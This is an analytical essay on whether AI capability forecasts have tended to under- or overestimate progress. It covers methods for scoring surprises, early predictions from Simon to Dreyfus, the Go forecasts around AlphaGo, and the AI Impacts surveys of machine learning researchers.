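# Whether AI Capability Surprises Have Run Mostly Upward or Downward

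## What counts as a capability surprise and how to count one

A capability surprise is a gap between what a named observer expected an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be able to do by a given date and what it could do. The surprise is upward if the system could do more than expected or could do it earlier, and downward if it could do less or could do it later. Such gaps arise partly because developers train a modern system on large amounts of data and then test it to find out what it has learned, rather than programming each ability into it.

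Much of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, such as several hundred mathematics problems. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Developers also run these models as agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands).

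### The sceptical claim

Sceptics hold that developers and commentators overestimate AI far more often than they underestimate it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) wrote that people had "overestimated again and again" what AI would do, in the 1960s, in the 1980s and, he believed, in the 2010s. He thought people would probably underestimate AI in the long run, but were badly misjudging how far off the long run was. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* suggests that one reason is that technologists who announce the end of a profession see its outward activity but know little about the expertise behind it.

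The claim bears on the fear of unknowing deployment, which is the release or internal use of a system with a dangerous capability that those responsible do not know it has. A company might release a model that can break into computer networks after concluding from its own tests that the model cannot. This fear assumes that the people closest to a system can seriously underestimate it. Sceptics argue that if errors run overwhelmingly the other way, developers will usually credit a system with powers it lacks, and a hidden dangerous capability is unlikely. Brooks argued more generally that mistaken predictions lead people to fear things that are not going to happen.

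### The parts of a surprise

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) defines a surprise as an unlikely event that happens or a likely one that doesn't. Applying this definition to AI requires an observer, a recorded expectation (the baseline), a task with a test of success, and a date. One case from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* has all four. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on general questions, gave a 2.3% chance to AI achieving gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The claim that "nobody thought a computer could do this" lacks a specific observer and a recorded expectation, and a prediction that AI will one day transform medicine lacks a test and a date.

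Deciding what counts as success is harder than one might expect. Since 2018, Brooks has graded his own dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel every January, marking each one as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In recent years he has added the label "hemming and hawing". Brooks (2026) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that it covers things that seem to have happened early but not in the way everyone had in mind, mostly because people behind the scenes still help the machine. A car that drives itself with occasional remote help counts as an early success only if the test allows that help.

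The choice of observer matters just as much. Brooks recalls that many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic, but he now finds his predictions slightly too optimistic overall. Readers who expected faster progress than he did must have had larger downward surprises from the same events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that benchmark forecasters who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to give more aggressive forecasts than those who expected it later, so the same score can fall below one group's forecasts and exceed the other's.

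The same release can surprise different groups in opposite directions. In an invented example, a company launches an agent for office work that completes 60% of the tasks on a new benchmark. In a newspaper poll a month earlier, the public's median guess was 25%. The developer had tested unfinished versions and recorded a forecast of 60%. Investors had heard the chief executive talk about replacing whole departments, and their median expectation in a bank's survey was 85%. The result was 35 points above the public's guess, equal to the developer's forecast, and 25 points below investors' expectation. A list of "AI surprises" could count the release as upward or downward, or leave it out.

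When the concern is unknowing deployment, the developer's expectation matters most directly. Developers can misjudge existing systems as well as future ones. They may credit a system with a capability it lacks (a false alarm) or overlook one it has (a miss). A poor record at forecasting future systems does not show how often they make either mistake.

### Outcome percentiles and the sign test

Many forecasters give a whole probability distribution, which makes it possible to measure the size of a surprise as well as its direction. Suppose a forecaster is predicting the best score on a benchmark at the end of next year. She sees a 10% chance that the score will be 30 or lower, a 50% chance that it will be 45 or lower, and a 90% chance that it will be 60 or lower. These scores are her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Her median forecast is 45, which means she thinks the result is as likely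 to exceed 45 as not.

At the end of the year, the best score is 67. To grade the forecast, an analyst draws a smooth curve through the forecaster's three stated values and reads off *F*(67), where *F*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gave to a score of *x* or lower. The outcome percentile is 100 × *F*(67), which is about 97 with a bell curve. The forecaster had, in effect, given a 3% chance to a score higher than 67, so the result is a large upward surprise for her.

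The exact percentile depends on the curve, because her three values don't specify how she would have divided the last 10% of probability among scores above 60. If she had spread it evenly between 60 and 100, the same result would fall near the 92nd percentile. Differences of a few percentile points at the extremes therefore deserve little weight unless the forecaster specified the tails herself.

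On some questions a lower number means faster progress, so the analyst must reverse the scale before combining them with the rest. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), which graded forecasts from the public forecasting site Metaculus, did this for questions about perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. After the reversal, a high percentile always means that AI progressed faster than the forecasters expected.

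A single outcome percentile is weak evidence about a forecaster, since even a good one should occasionally see a result near her 97th percentile. If her forecasts are unbiased and suitably wide, the percentiles from many questions should spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a tenth of the results below her 10th percentile and half below her median. Clustering near the top means that she keeps underestimating progress, and clustering near the bottom means that she keeps overestimating it. Clustering at both ends means that she is overconfident but doesn't lean in either direction, so she gets large surprises both upward and downward.

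A sign test checks for a lean using only which side of the median each result fell on. If there is no lean, each result is like the toss of a fair coin. If 15 of 20 results land above the median, it is reasonable to conclude that there is a lean, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 4% of the time. Thirteen of 20 would be very weak evidence, because a fair coin does that or worse about a quarter of the time.

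The sign test assumes that results are independent, like coin tosses, but AI questions often are not. One strong frontier model can raise the best score on ten benchmarks in the same month, in which case 15 results out of 20 may be no stronger evidence than a handful of independent ones. The sign test also treats a result at the 51st percentile the same as one at the 99th. Prieto instead used a test that compares the whole set of percentiles with an even spread. This test can detect clustering at both ends as well as a lean in one direction, but it also assumes independent questions.

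### How a tally goes wrong

A count of surprises depends on accurate baselines, and memory is a poor source of them. People who know how an event turned out tend to overstate how likely it looked beforehand, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) describes the original experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar episode, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, followed by four possible outcomes. One group was not told the result. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence saying that a different outcome had occurred, so three of the four received a false report. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage.

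In all 24 comparisons in Fischhoff's first experiment, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than uninformed students did. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the estimate for a British victory was 33.8% among uninformed students and 57.2% among those told it had happened. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked them to guess what other, uninformed students had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. Anyone who tries today to reconstruct what "everyone" expected of a language model in 2020 faces much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

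People misremember their own forecasts too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, and Fischhoff and Beyth later asked them, without warning, to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% remembered giving lower ones, which is close to chance. If the same asymmetry holds for AI, people will forget upward surprises (unlikely things that happened) more than downward ones (likely things that did not), and a tally based on recollection will lean downward, in the sceptics' favour. It is far from certain that the asymmetry does hold, because Fischhoff and Beyth themselves suggested that it might have come from the Nixon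 trips, which observers noted more for what failed to happen.

The strength of hindsight bias is also unclear. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work and two failures. The successful one, with 890 participants, found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the informed and the uninformed; when they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12. According to *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias*, astonishment can shrink the bias or even reverse it when people take the feeling as a sign that their forecast was far off. Using forecasts written down at the time avoids these problems.

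Written forecasts pose another problem because the famous ones are not typical. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including the hopes of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. Such cases can show how predictions go wrong but not how often, because a cautious forecast from the 1960s that proved roughly right would be unlikely to become famous.

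Public predictions about AI probably tend to be too early. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) argues that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and that predictions of imminent progress are more likely to be published. By its rough estimate, expert optimism makes the median predicted date of human-level AI around two decades earlier, and selective publication makes it less than a decade earlier. A collection of public statements could therefore show many downward surprises even if people who made no public statements had unbiased expectations. News coverage can have the opposite effect, since a benchmark that falls years ahead of forecasts is more newsworthy than one that falls on schedule.

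Such collections tend to leave out the expectations that proved correct, so they can't show what share were wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 public statements that AI systems will soon do something prove wrong, as do 8 of 10 statements that they will not. Overestimates then outnumber underestimates by almost four to one, even though 80% of the negative predictions were wrong, compared with 30% of the positive ones. A single spectacular error should also be judged alongside the forecaster's other predictions. A forecaster who gives each of 50 independent milestones a 2.3% chance should expect about one of them to happen, and that forecast will look like a blunder to anyone who hasn't seen the other 49.

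Sceptics' scorecards can have the same weakness. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, but he chose the questions and graded the answers himself. He also predicts that artificial general intelligence, a system with the breadth of human ability, will not arrive in 2026, and says few people would now publicly disagree. Being right about something so widely accepted is weak evidence that other people overestimate AI.

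The date of grading can bias the count toward upward surprises. Suppose forecasters gave 2030 as their median date for each of ten milestones, and that five will arrive before then and five after. An analyst who grades the forecasts at the end of 2027 might find that two milestones have arrived, both early. None can be late yet, so every surprise counted is upward, even though the forecasts are unbiased. Analysts can avoid this by grading all the questions whose deadlines have passed, and only those. Even then, a partial sample can mislead. When Prieto graded the Metaculus forecasts in June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and since some questions ran for more than six years, the results reflected short-range forecasting more than long-range forecasting.

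The wording of a prediction determines which kind of error can show up first. Brooks marks some of his with "no earlier than" a year and others with "by" a year. A "no earlier than 2035" prediction can fail tomorrow but can't succeed until 2035, while a "by 2035" prediction can succeed tomorrow but can't fail until the end of that year. Brooks has completed eight of the 32 annual reviews he promised, but relatively few of his dates fall in the remaining years, so his record is probably less lopsided than that fraction implies.

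## Public predictions from the 1950s to AlphaGo

People have made public, dated predictions about AI for about seventy years, and the dates for many of them have passed. Muehlhauser (2016) studied the early ones for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, partly to examine the view that because AI has been overhyped before, current promises must be exaggerated too. He traced many famous statements to their original sources and read them in context. He concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers have often exaggerated the best-known examples of it.

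### The early optimists

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made four forecasts in a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Within ten years, he said, a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), would prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of statements about programs. The chess forecast took forty years to come true instead of ten. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020).

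The forecast about mathematics is harder to grade, because Simon didn't say what would make a theorem important. In the years after the talk, a geometry program produced a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby announced that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Gelernter, who wrote the program, predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, a prediction Dreyfus could already count as a failure.

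Simon made his most quoted prediction in 1960, writing that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level intelligence, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical environments, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. But Simon was describing comparative advantage, the economic principle that people will keep doing the work in which machines outperform them least, even if machines could do all of it. The passage therefore qualifies his forecast about employment more than his forecast about capability, which was badly wrong if read literally.

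Another founder, Marvin Minsky, supposedly told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article was unreliable on simpler matters. Its author, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a robot that could barely negotiate straight corridors, could explore the moon for months at a time. Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. In 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, so he was too optimistic even without the *Life* quotation.

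In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine, one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, would arrive before the end of the century. In 1970 he put its arrival at about 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates passed without such a machine. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's central date moved 16 years later.

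Other experts expected much less. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, but in 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines outsmarting people was a long way off, if it ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Muehlhauser thinks that he too might have shared the optimism after talking to Simon and Minsky for a few hours, but that a week's study would probably have brought him closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that this is hard to judge in hindsight.

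### The 1972 survey and the AI winters

In the earliest expert survey that Muehlhauser found, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated in 1972 when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% answered within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was clearly too early. The second group's window closed in 2022, and few people would say such a system existed by then. The remaining 42% were right that it would take more than half a century, though some may have expected several centuries and could still prove too pessimistic.

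These answers were far more cautious than the famous quotations. Armstrong and colleagues cite the survey as one piece of evidence that experts who choose to publish predictions differ from the rest of their field. The survey's date could also explain part of the difference, since by 1972 the researchers had seen several early hopes fail.

Funders also saw early predictions fail. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no one had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. Five of its agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over roughly a decade, according to Dreyfus. Around 1973 DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced its spending on AI, and a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research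 at all but two universities. Some historians call this the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall after high expectations.

The winters are weaker evidence of downward surprises than they appear. A budget cut suggests that the funder was disappointed, but it doesn't show what the funder had expected, and it can have other causes. For instance, Congress had required DARPA, through the Mansfield Amendment, to favour research tied to specific missions over basic science. Historians also disagree about when the first winter happened. Nils Nilsson, himself an AI researcher, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom times.

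The boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about products like this one, and that few people expected human-level AI to follow soon. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the enthusiasm, researchers introduced the term "AI winter" because they feared expectations had risen too high, so any later disappointment among investors can't have greatly surprised them.

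Experts had grown more cautious about human-level AI by then. One collection of 65 published forecasts contains only three made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. A tally of dated predictions will therefore include the optimism of the 1960s but very little of the caution that replaced it.

### Dreyfus and the limits of computers

Dreyfus was the best-known critic of the early optimists, and he too made large errors. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, he noted that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess, with only two years left before Simon's deadline. He also argued that programs faced a deeper problem than slow progress. To evaluate a position, a program has to judge which pieces are in danger, but that depends on the stage of the game, who is attacking and whether a forced checkmate is possible, which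 may in turn depend on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that a program would play crudely if it used crude fixed definitions and get stuck in a loop if it tried to take everything into account. He thought people avoid this problem by keeping their concepts vague and sharpening them only as far as a decision requires.

Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could handle complex games such as chess and Go only to a small extent, and that everyday language was entirely beyond them. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The defeat showed that a program could now beat an amateur but not much more, since Greenblatt, according to CASTAC, remarked that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player. Popular accounts embellish the story. *MacHack Attack* says Dreyfus had asserted that no program could beat a ten-year-old,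 but his 1965 paper reports that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in October 1960.

Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was thus a downward surprise relative to Simon's forecast and an upward one relative to Dreyfus's supposed limit. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless call Dreyfus's paper astoundingly prescient. He had seen that the methods of the 1960s would fail on ambiguity and context, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade. They think he pushed the point too far, because by 2014, when they wrote, digital computers could translate most passages understandably and had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which depends on ambiguous language. Muehlhauser is more forgiving, because Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of his day. On that reading, later systems built on different principles don't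 refute him.

Dreyfus gave an argument, but other confident predictions that something couldn't be done seem to have rested on little more than the speaker's inability to see how to do it. The mathematician George Polya thought that nobody could ever build a machine to draw probabilistic inferences, 34 years before Judea Pearl's work made such machines practical. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay collecting such cases, suggests that people mistake their ignorance of a solution for evidence that the solution is far away. It adds that "this won't happen soon" sounds like scientific caution even when it is as bold as the opposite claim. Readers of the essay objected that its examples were hand-picked and that it ignored pessimistic predictions that came true.

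### Expectations about Go

After Deep Blue, attention moved to Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at it. AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016, at least eighty years sooner than Hut had estimated.

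Later expectations were much closer. Oremus (2016), in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, cites a May 2014 *Wired* article in which Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the leading Go programs, suggested that victory was about a decade away. After the Fan Hui match, he said it had happened faster than he thought. The journalist Cade Metz, whom Guess quotes, reported that leading AI experts outside Google had doubted in January 2016 that a breakthrough would come soon. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui by then, but DeepMind had not yet announced the result. People inside the company had information that outside experts lacked, so an upward surprise for the field need not have been one for the developer.

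Most of the evidence that experts widely expected Go to take another ten years dates from after AlphaGo's victory. In the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), the researcher Victoria Krakovna says that many experts had not expected AI to master the game in the next decade. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* gives a similar figure. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis writes that the victory came a decade before many experts thought possible, though he runs DeepMind and has an obvious interest in that account. Nobody seems to have surveyed Go experts rigorously beforehand, and some researchers had publicly called Coulom's estimate too pessimistic before the announcement.

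The result also looks less surprising given how earlier programs had improved. Go players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player gets at the start to even the game. By one estimate, programs had been improving by about one stone a year for decades. In March 2012, a program called Zen beat one of the world's best players with a four-stone handicap. On that trend, programs would have matched the best humans about five years later, around 2017, and AlphaGo arrived a year before that.

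Zen was apparently the work of a single programmer, while AlphaGo had a team of researchers and Google's computing power. More hardware lets a program examine more positions before each move, so some of AlphaGo's lead over the trend may reflect spending. The estimate of Zen's strength could also be off by one or two stones, enough to shift the projected date by a year or two. People also made this argument largely in hindsight, when it was easy to pick the trend that fitted. Still, anyone who had extended the trend line in 2012 would have made a more accurate prediction than Coulom did in 2014.

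### The trouble with famous predictions

Armstrong and colleagues found overconfidence in all five of their famous cases, whether the prediction was optimistic or pessimistic about AI. The contrast between Dreyfus and the 1955 Dartmouth proposal struck them most. The Dartmouth group included people who had designed computers, and it had divided the problem into sensible parts, while Dreyfus was an outsider contradicting specialists. Any reasonable judge at the time would have trusted the proposal more. The group had watched computers do mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and had no particular reason to suspect that parsing English would be much harder.

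Armstrong and colleagues call the Dartmouth proposal's predictions very wrong, but that is true only if the predictions are read as a promise to solve the problems it listed. McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon hoped that ten people working for a summer could make "a significant advance" on one or more of those problems, such as getting machines to use language. Taken literally, that is a modest goal.

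Armstrong and colleagues graded everything the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted for 2009 in a book published ten years earlier, which partly avoids the bias towards bold, memorable predictions. They split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were "unclassifiable". Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. Unlike a list of quotations, the volunteers' assessments give an error rate, but it is for one unusually prolific optimist and is weak evidence about other forecasters.

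Larger collections of predictions also have gaps. Armstrong and colleagues also examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. They found the same pattern among experts and non-experts, although AI Impacts warns that errors in the analysis cast doubt on that comparison. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in the related collection and found that only five came from the earliest AI scientists, while 41 came from either a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

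A collection of dated forecasts also leaves out most pessimists, because people who think something is impossible rarely give a year for it. Such a tally counts Simon's ten-year forecast and Good's forecast for 1978 as errors but omits Dreyfus's claim about everyday language. The archives still show that well-informed people have misjudged AI by decades in both directions. Measuring how often each error happens requires asking a defined group the same question in advance and keeping every answer, as the 1972 survey did with 67 people.

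## Surveys that asked AI researchers for milestone dates

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 things, such as fold laundry, win the World Series of Poker and write a high-school history essay. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results.

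People with strong views may have been more likely to reply. To limit this bias, Grace and colleagues kept the survey to 12 minutes and did not mention its subject in the invitation. Respondents differed only slightly from a sample of non-respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. Most respondents (82%) worked in universities, so the answers represent the field at large better than they represent the companies that build the most capable models. Each milestone question went to a random subset of respondents, sometimes as few as 24.

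AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, has repeated the survey three times. The summer 2022 survey had 738 respondents, only about 6% of whom had also answered in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues instead of two and drew 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts announced the results of the fourth survey, held in December 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

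*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, dates the fourth survey's publication to September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. AI Impacts had sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from.

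### Six early and six late, then nine early and none late

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander graded the first two surveys with the help of three judges. He compared the year AI reached each milestone with the median year researchers had given. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the 2016 medians and six that came later. Only one result fell outside the range the researchers had thought likely. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

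His tables give a slightly different count. Three milestones arrived up to a year after their median dates, and five more had not arrived by theirs, so eight were late. He also marks two milestones (transcribing accented speech, and building a 3D model of a scene from video) as reached in his 2016 table but unreached in his 2022 table. If neither had been reached, the count for 2016 would be four early and eight late. Twelve fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 39% of the time, so neither count is good evidence that milestones tend to arrive early or late.

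The result also depends on how the forecasts are summarised. Alexander used median answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves, which often gave later dates. Alexander's medians put 28 of the 32 milestones at 2026 or earlier, but the averaged curves put only 20 of them within ten years. The history essay impressed Alexander most, because its median date was 2023 and he judged that AI had reached it that year. Grace and colleagues had published a date of 2026 for high-school essays, which would make the same event a three-year upward surprise.

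In 2023, Alexander counted nine milestones that had been met before their median dates in the 2022 survey and none that were late. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024, for Angry Birds.

Eight of the nine early milestones arrived before the year by which researchers had given them even a 10% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should arrive that early by the time the 10% year has passed for all of them. If the milestones were also independent, the chance of eight or more doing so would be only about 1%.

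The nine milestones were far from independent. The judges ruled that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey ended, met five of them on its own. AI had met three others before the survey began, by winning at poker in 2019 and by sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and writing simple sorting programs in 2021. The ninth was the history essay. Without the three that AI had already met, at least five of the remaining 29 milestones beat their 10% date, when about three were expected to. Chance could easily produce that difference, particularly when one product accounts for most of it.

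The size of the errors is harder to excuse. ChatGPT met five milestones three months after researchers had predicted they were four to ten years away. This is good evidence of a large upward surprise about language models, but it should count as roughly one surprise rather than nine.

Researchers gave median dates of 2025 to 2027 for three milestones that AI had already reached, so they missed existing capabilities as well as forecasting poorly. Grace had kept these milestones so that the survey waves would match, and respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. Alexander replies that respondents gave similar dates for the ChatGPT milestones, which nobody had yet achieved. That shows they were bad at forecasting those tasks, but it doesn't rule out confusion about the other three. Most respondents had not built the systems, so their mistakes don't show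 that developers overlook what their own systems can do.

Grading forecasts by the date of a demonstration also makes progress look slower than it was under the definition the researchers were given. In 2023, Grace and colleagues told respondents that a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of earlier waves. A task can be feasible in this sense long before anyone does it. Angry Birds might be an example, since few laboratories have much reason to spend heavily on it.

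### Which verdicts later progress could change

Most of the median dates forecast in 2016 will have passed by the end of 2026, but for several milestones it was already clear in 2023 whether AI had reached them earlier or later than forecast. The table shows six of these milestones, with Alexander's medians and verdicts.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Verdict in 2023 | Surprise relative to 2016 median |
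|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not reached | Downward |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not reached | Downward |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | Not reached | Downward |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Reached | None (upward relative to the published date of 2026) |
| Match top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Not reached | Upward if reached before 2051 |
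| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not reached | Upward if reached before 2066 |

If Alexander's verdicts are right, Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry are downward surprises relative to the 2016 medians, and any later success limits only how late they were. The feasibility definition leaves some room for dispute about the two games, because a well-funded laboratory might have won at them sooner if it had tried.

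The 2016 median dates for the two mathematical milestones, by contrast, are still decades away, so AI cannot yet be late in reaching them. AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 makes the Putnam date, 2051, look far too late, although the Putnam is a different contest, for undergraduates, and success in one does not establish success in the other. If AI matches the top Putnam competitors by the end of 2026, it will be about 25 years ahead of the 2016 median but only about a year ahead of the 2022 median.

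Researchers moved their forecasts earlier before AI reached these milestones, which removed most of the potential surprise. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast moved 24 years earlier for the Putnam, 29 for publishable theorems and 14 for writing a bestselling novel, although AI had done none of these things. Some of that movement may be noise, because few people answered each question in 2016 and few took part twice. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast in 2023 put publishable theorems 22 years away, later than the 2022 median, though the two figures come from different methods.

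### Almost the same question, decades apart

All four surveys also asked about human-level AI, in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the surveys called "high-level machine intelligence". Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, with machines able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But in 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and did not give a 50% chance of all occupations being fully automatable until 2138.

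| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about concrete cases may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents might also have associated occupations with physical work or, though told to consider only feasibility, thought about when employers would adopt AI. Alexander thinks most respondents had never formed a view and made one up on the spot, in which case small changes in wording could have large effects.

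Forecasts also depend on how the question asks for probabilities. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability for each. A person with a settled view would give the same forecast either way. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues average the two because they don't know which is more accurate.

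These effects limit what the surveys can show about surprises. If AI can first do every task in 2070, that will be nine years later than the forecast from one 2016 question and 68 years earlier than the forecast from the other. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. It combines the answers to the two 2023 questions and gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

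Who is surveyed can also change the dates. In 2016, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected it to take 30 years for machines to do every task, compared with 74 years for those whose first degree was from North America. In 2023, the Asian group still predicted earlier dates than everyone else, but by only 11 years.

Even so, the change between 2022 and 2023 was probably real. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving only one year earlier in the previous six. In the 2023 survey, even the group that gave later dates expected this sooner than the combined 2022 forecast had. Grace and colleagues also found that adding four venues had no notable effect on opinion. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and the shift suggests that researchers had seen more progress than they expected.

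A revised forecast is weaker evidence than an outcome, because the researchers could have overreacted. Their forecasts for the individual milestones changed much less. Of the 32 dates, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. The early end of the distribution for machines doing every task moved later. In 2016 researchers gave a 10% chance that this would happen by 2025, and in 2023 they gave the same chance that it would happen by 2027.

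### Dates that recede and tasks in the wrong order

Alexander found that the median milestone's forecast date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. That is halfway between no change, if researchers had kept to their 2016 forecasts, and the six-year shift that would have resulted if they had kept saying "about five years away". The mean shift was only about one year later, because the dates for the Putnam, publishable theorems and the bestselling novel moved much earlier.

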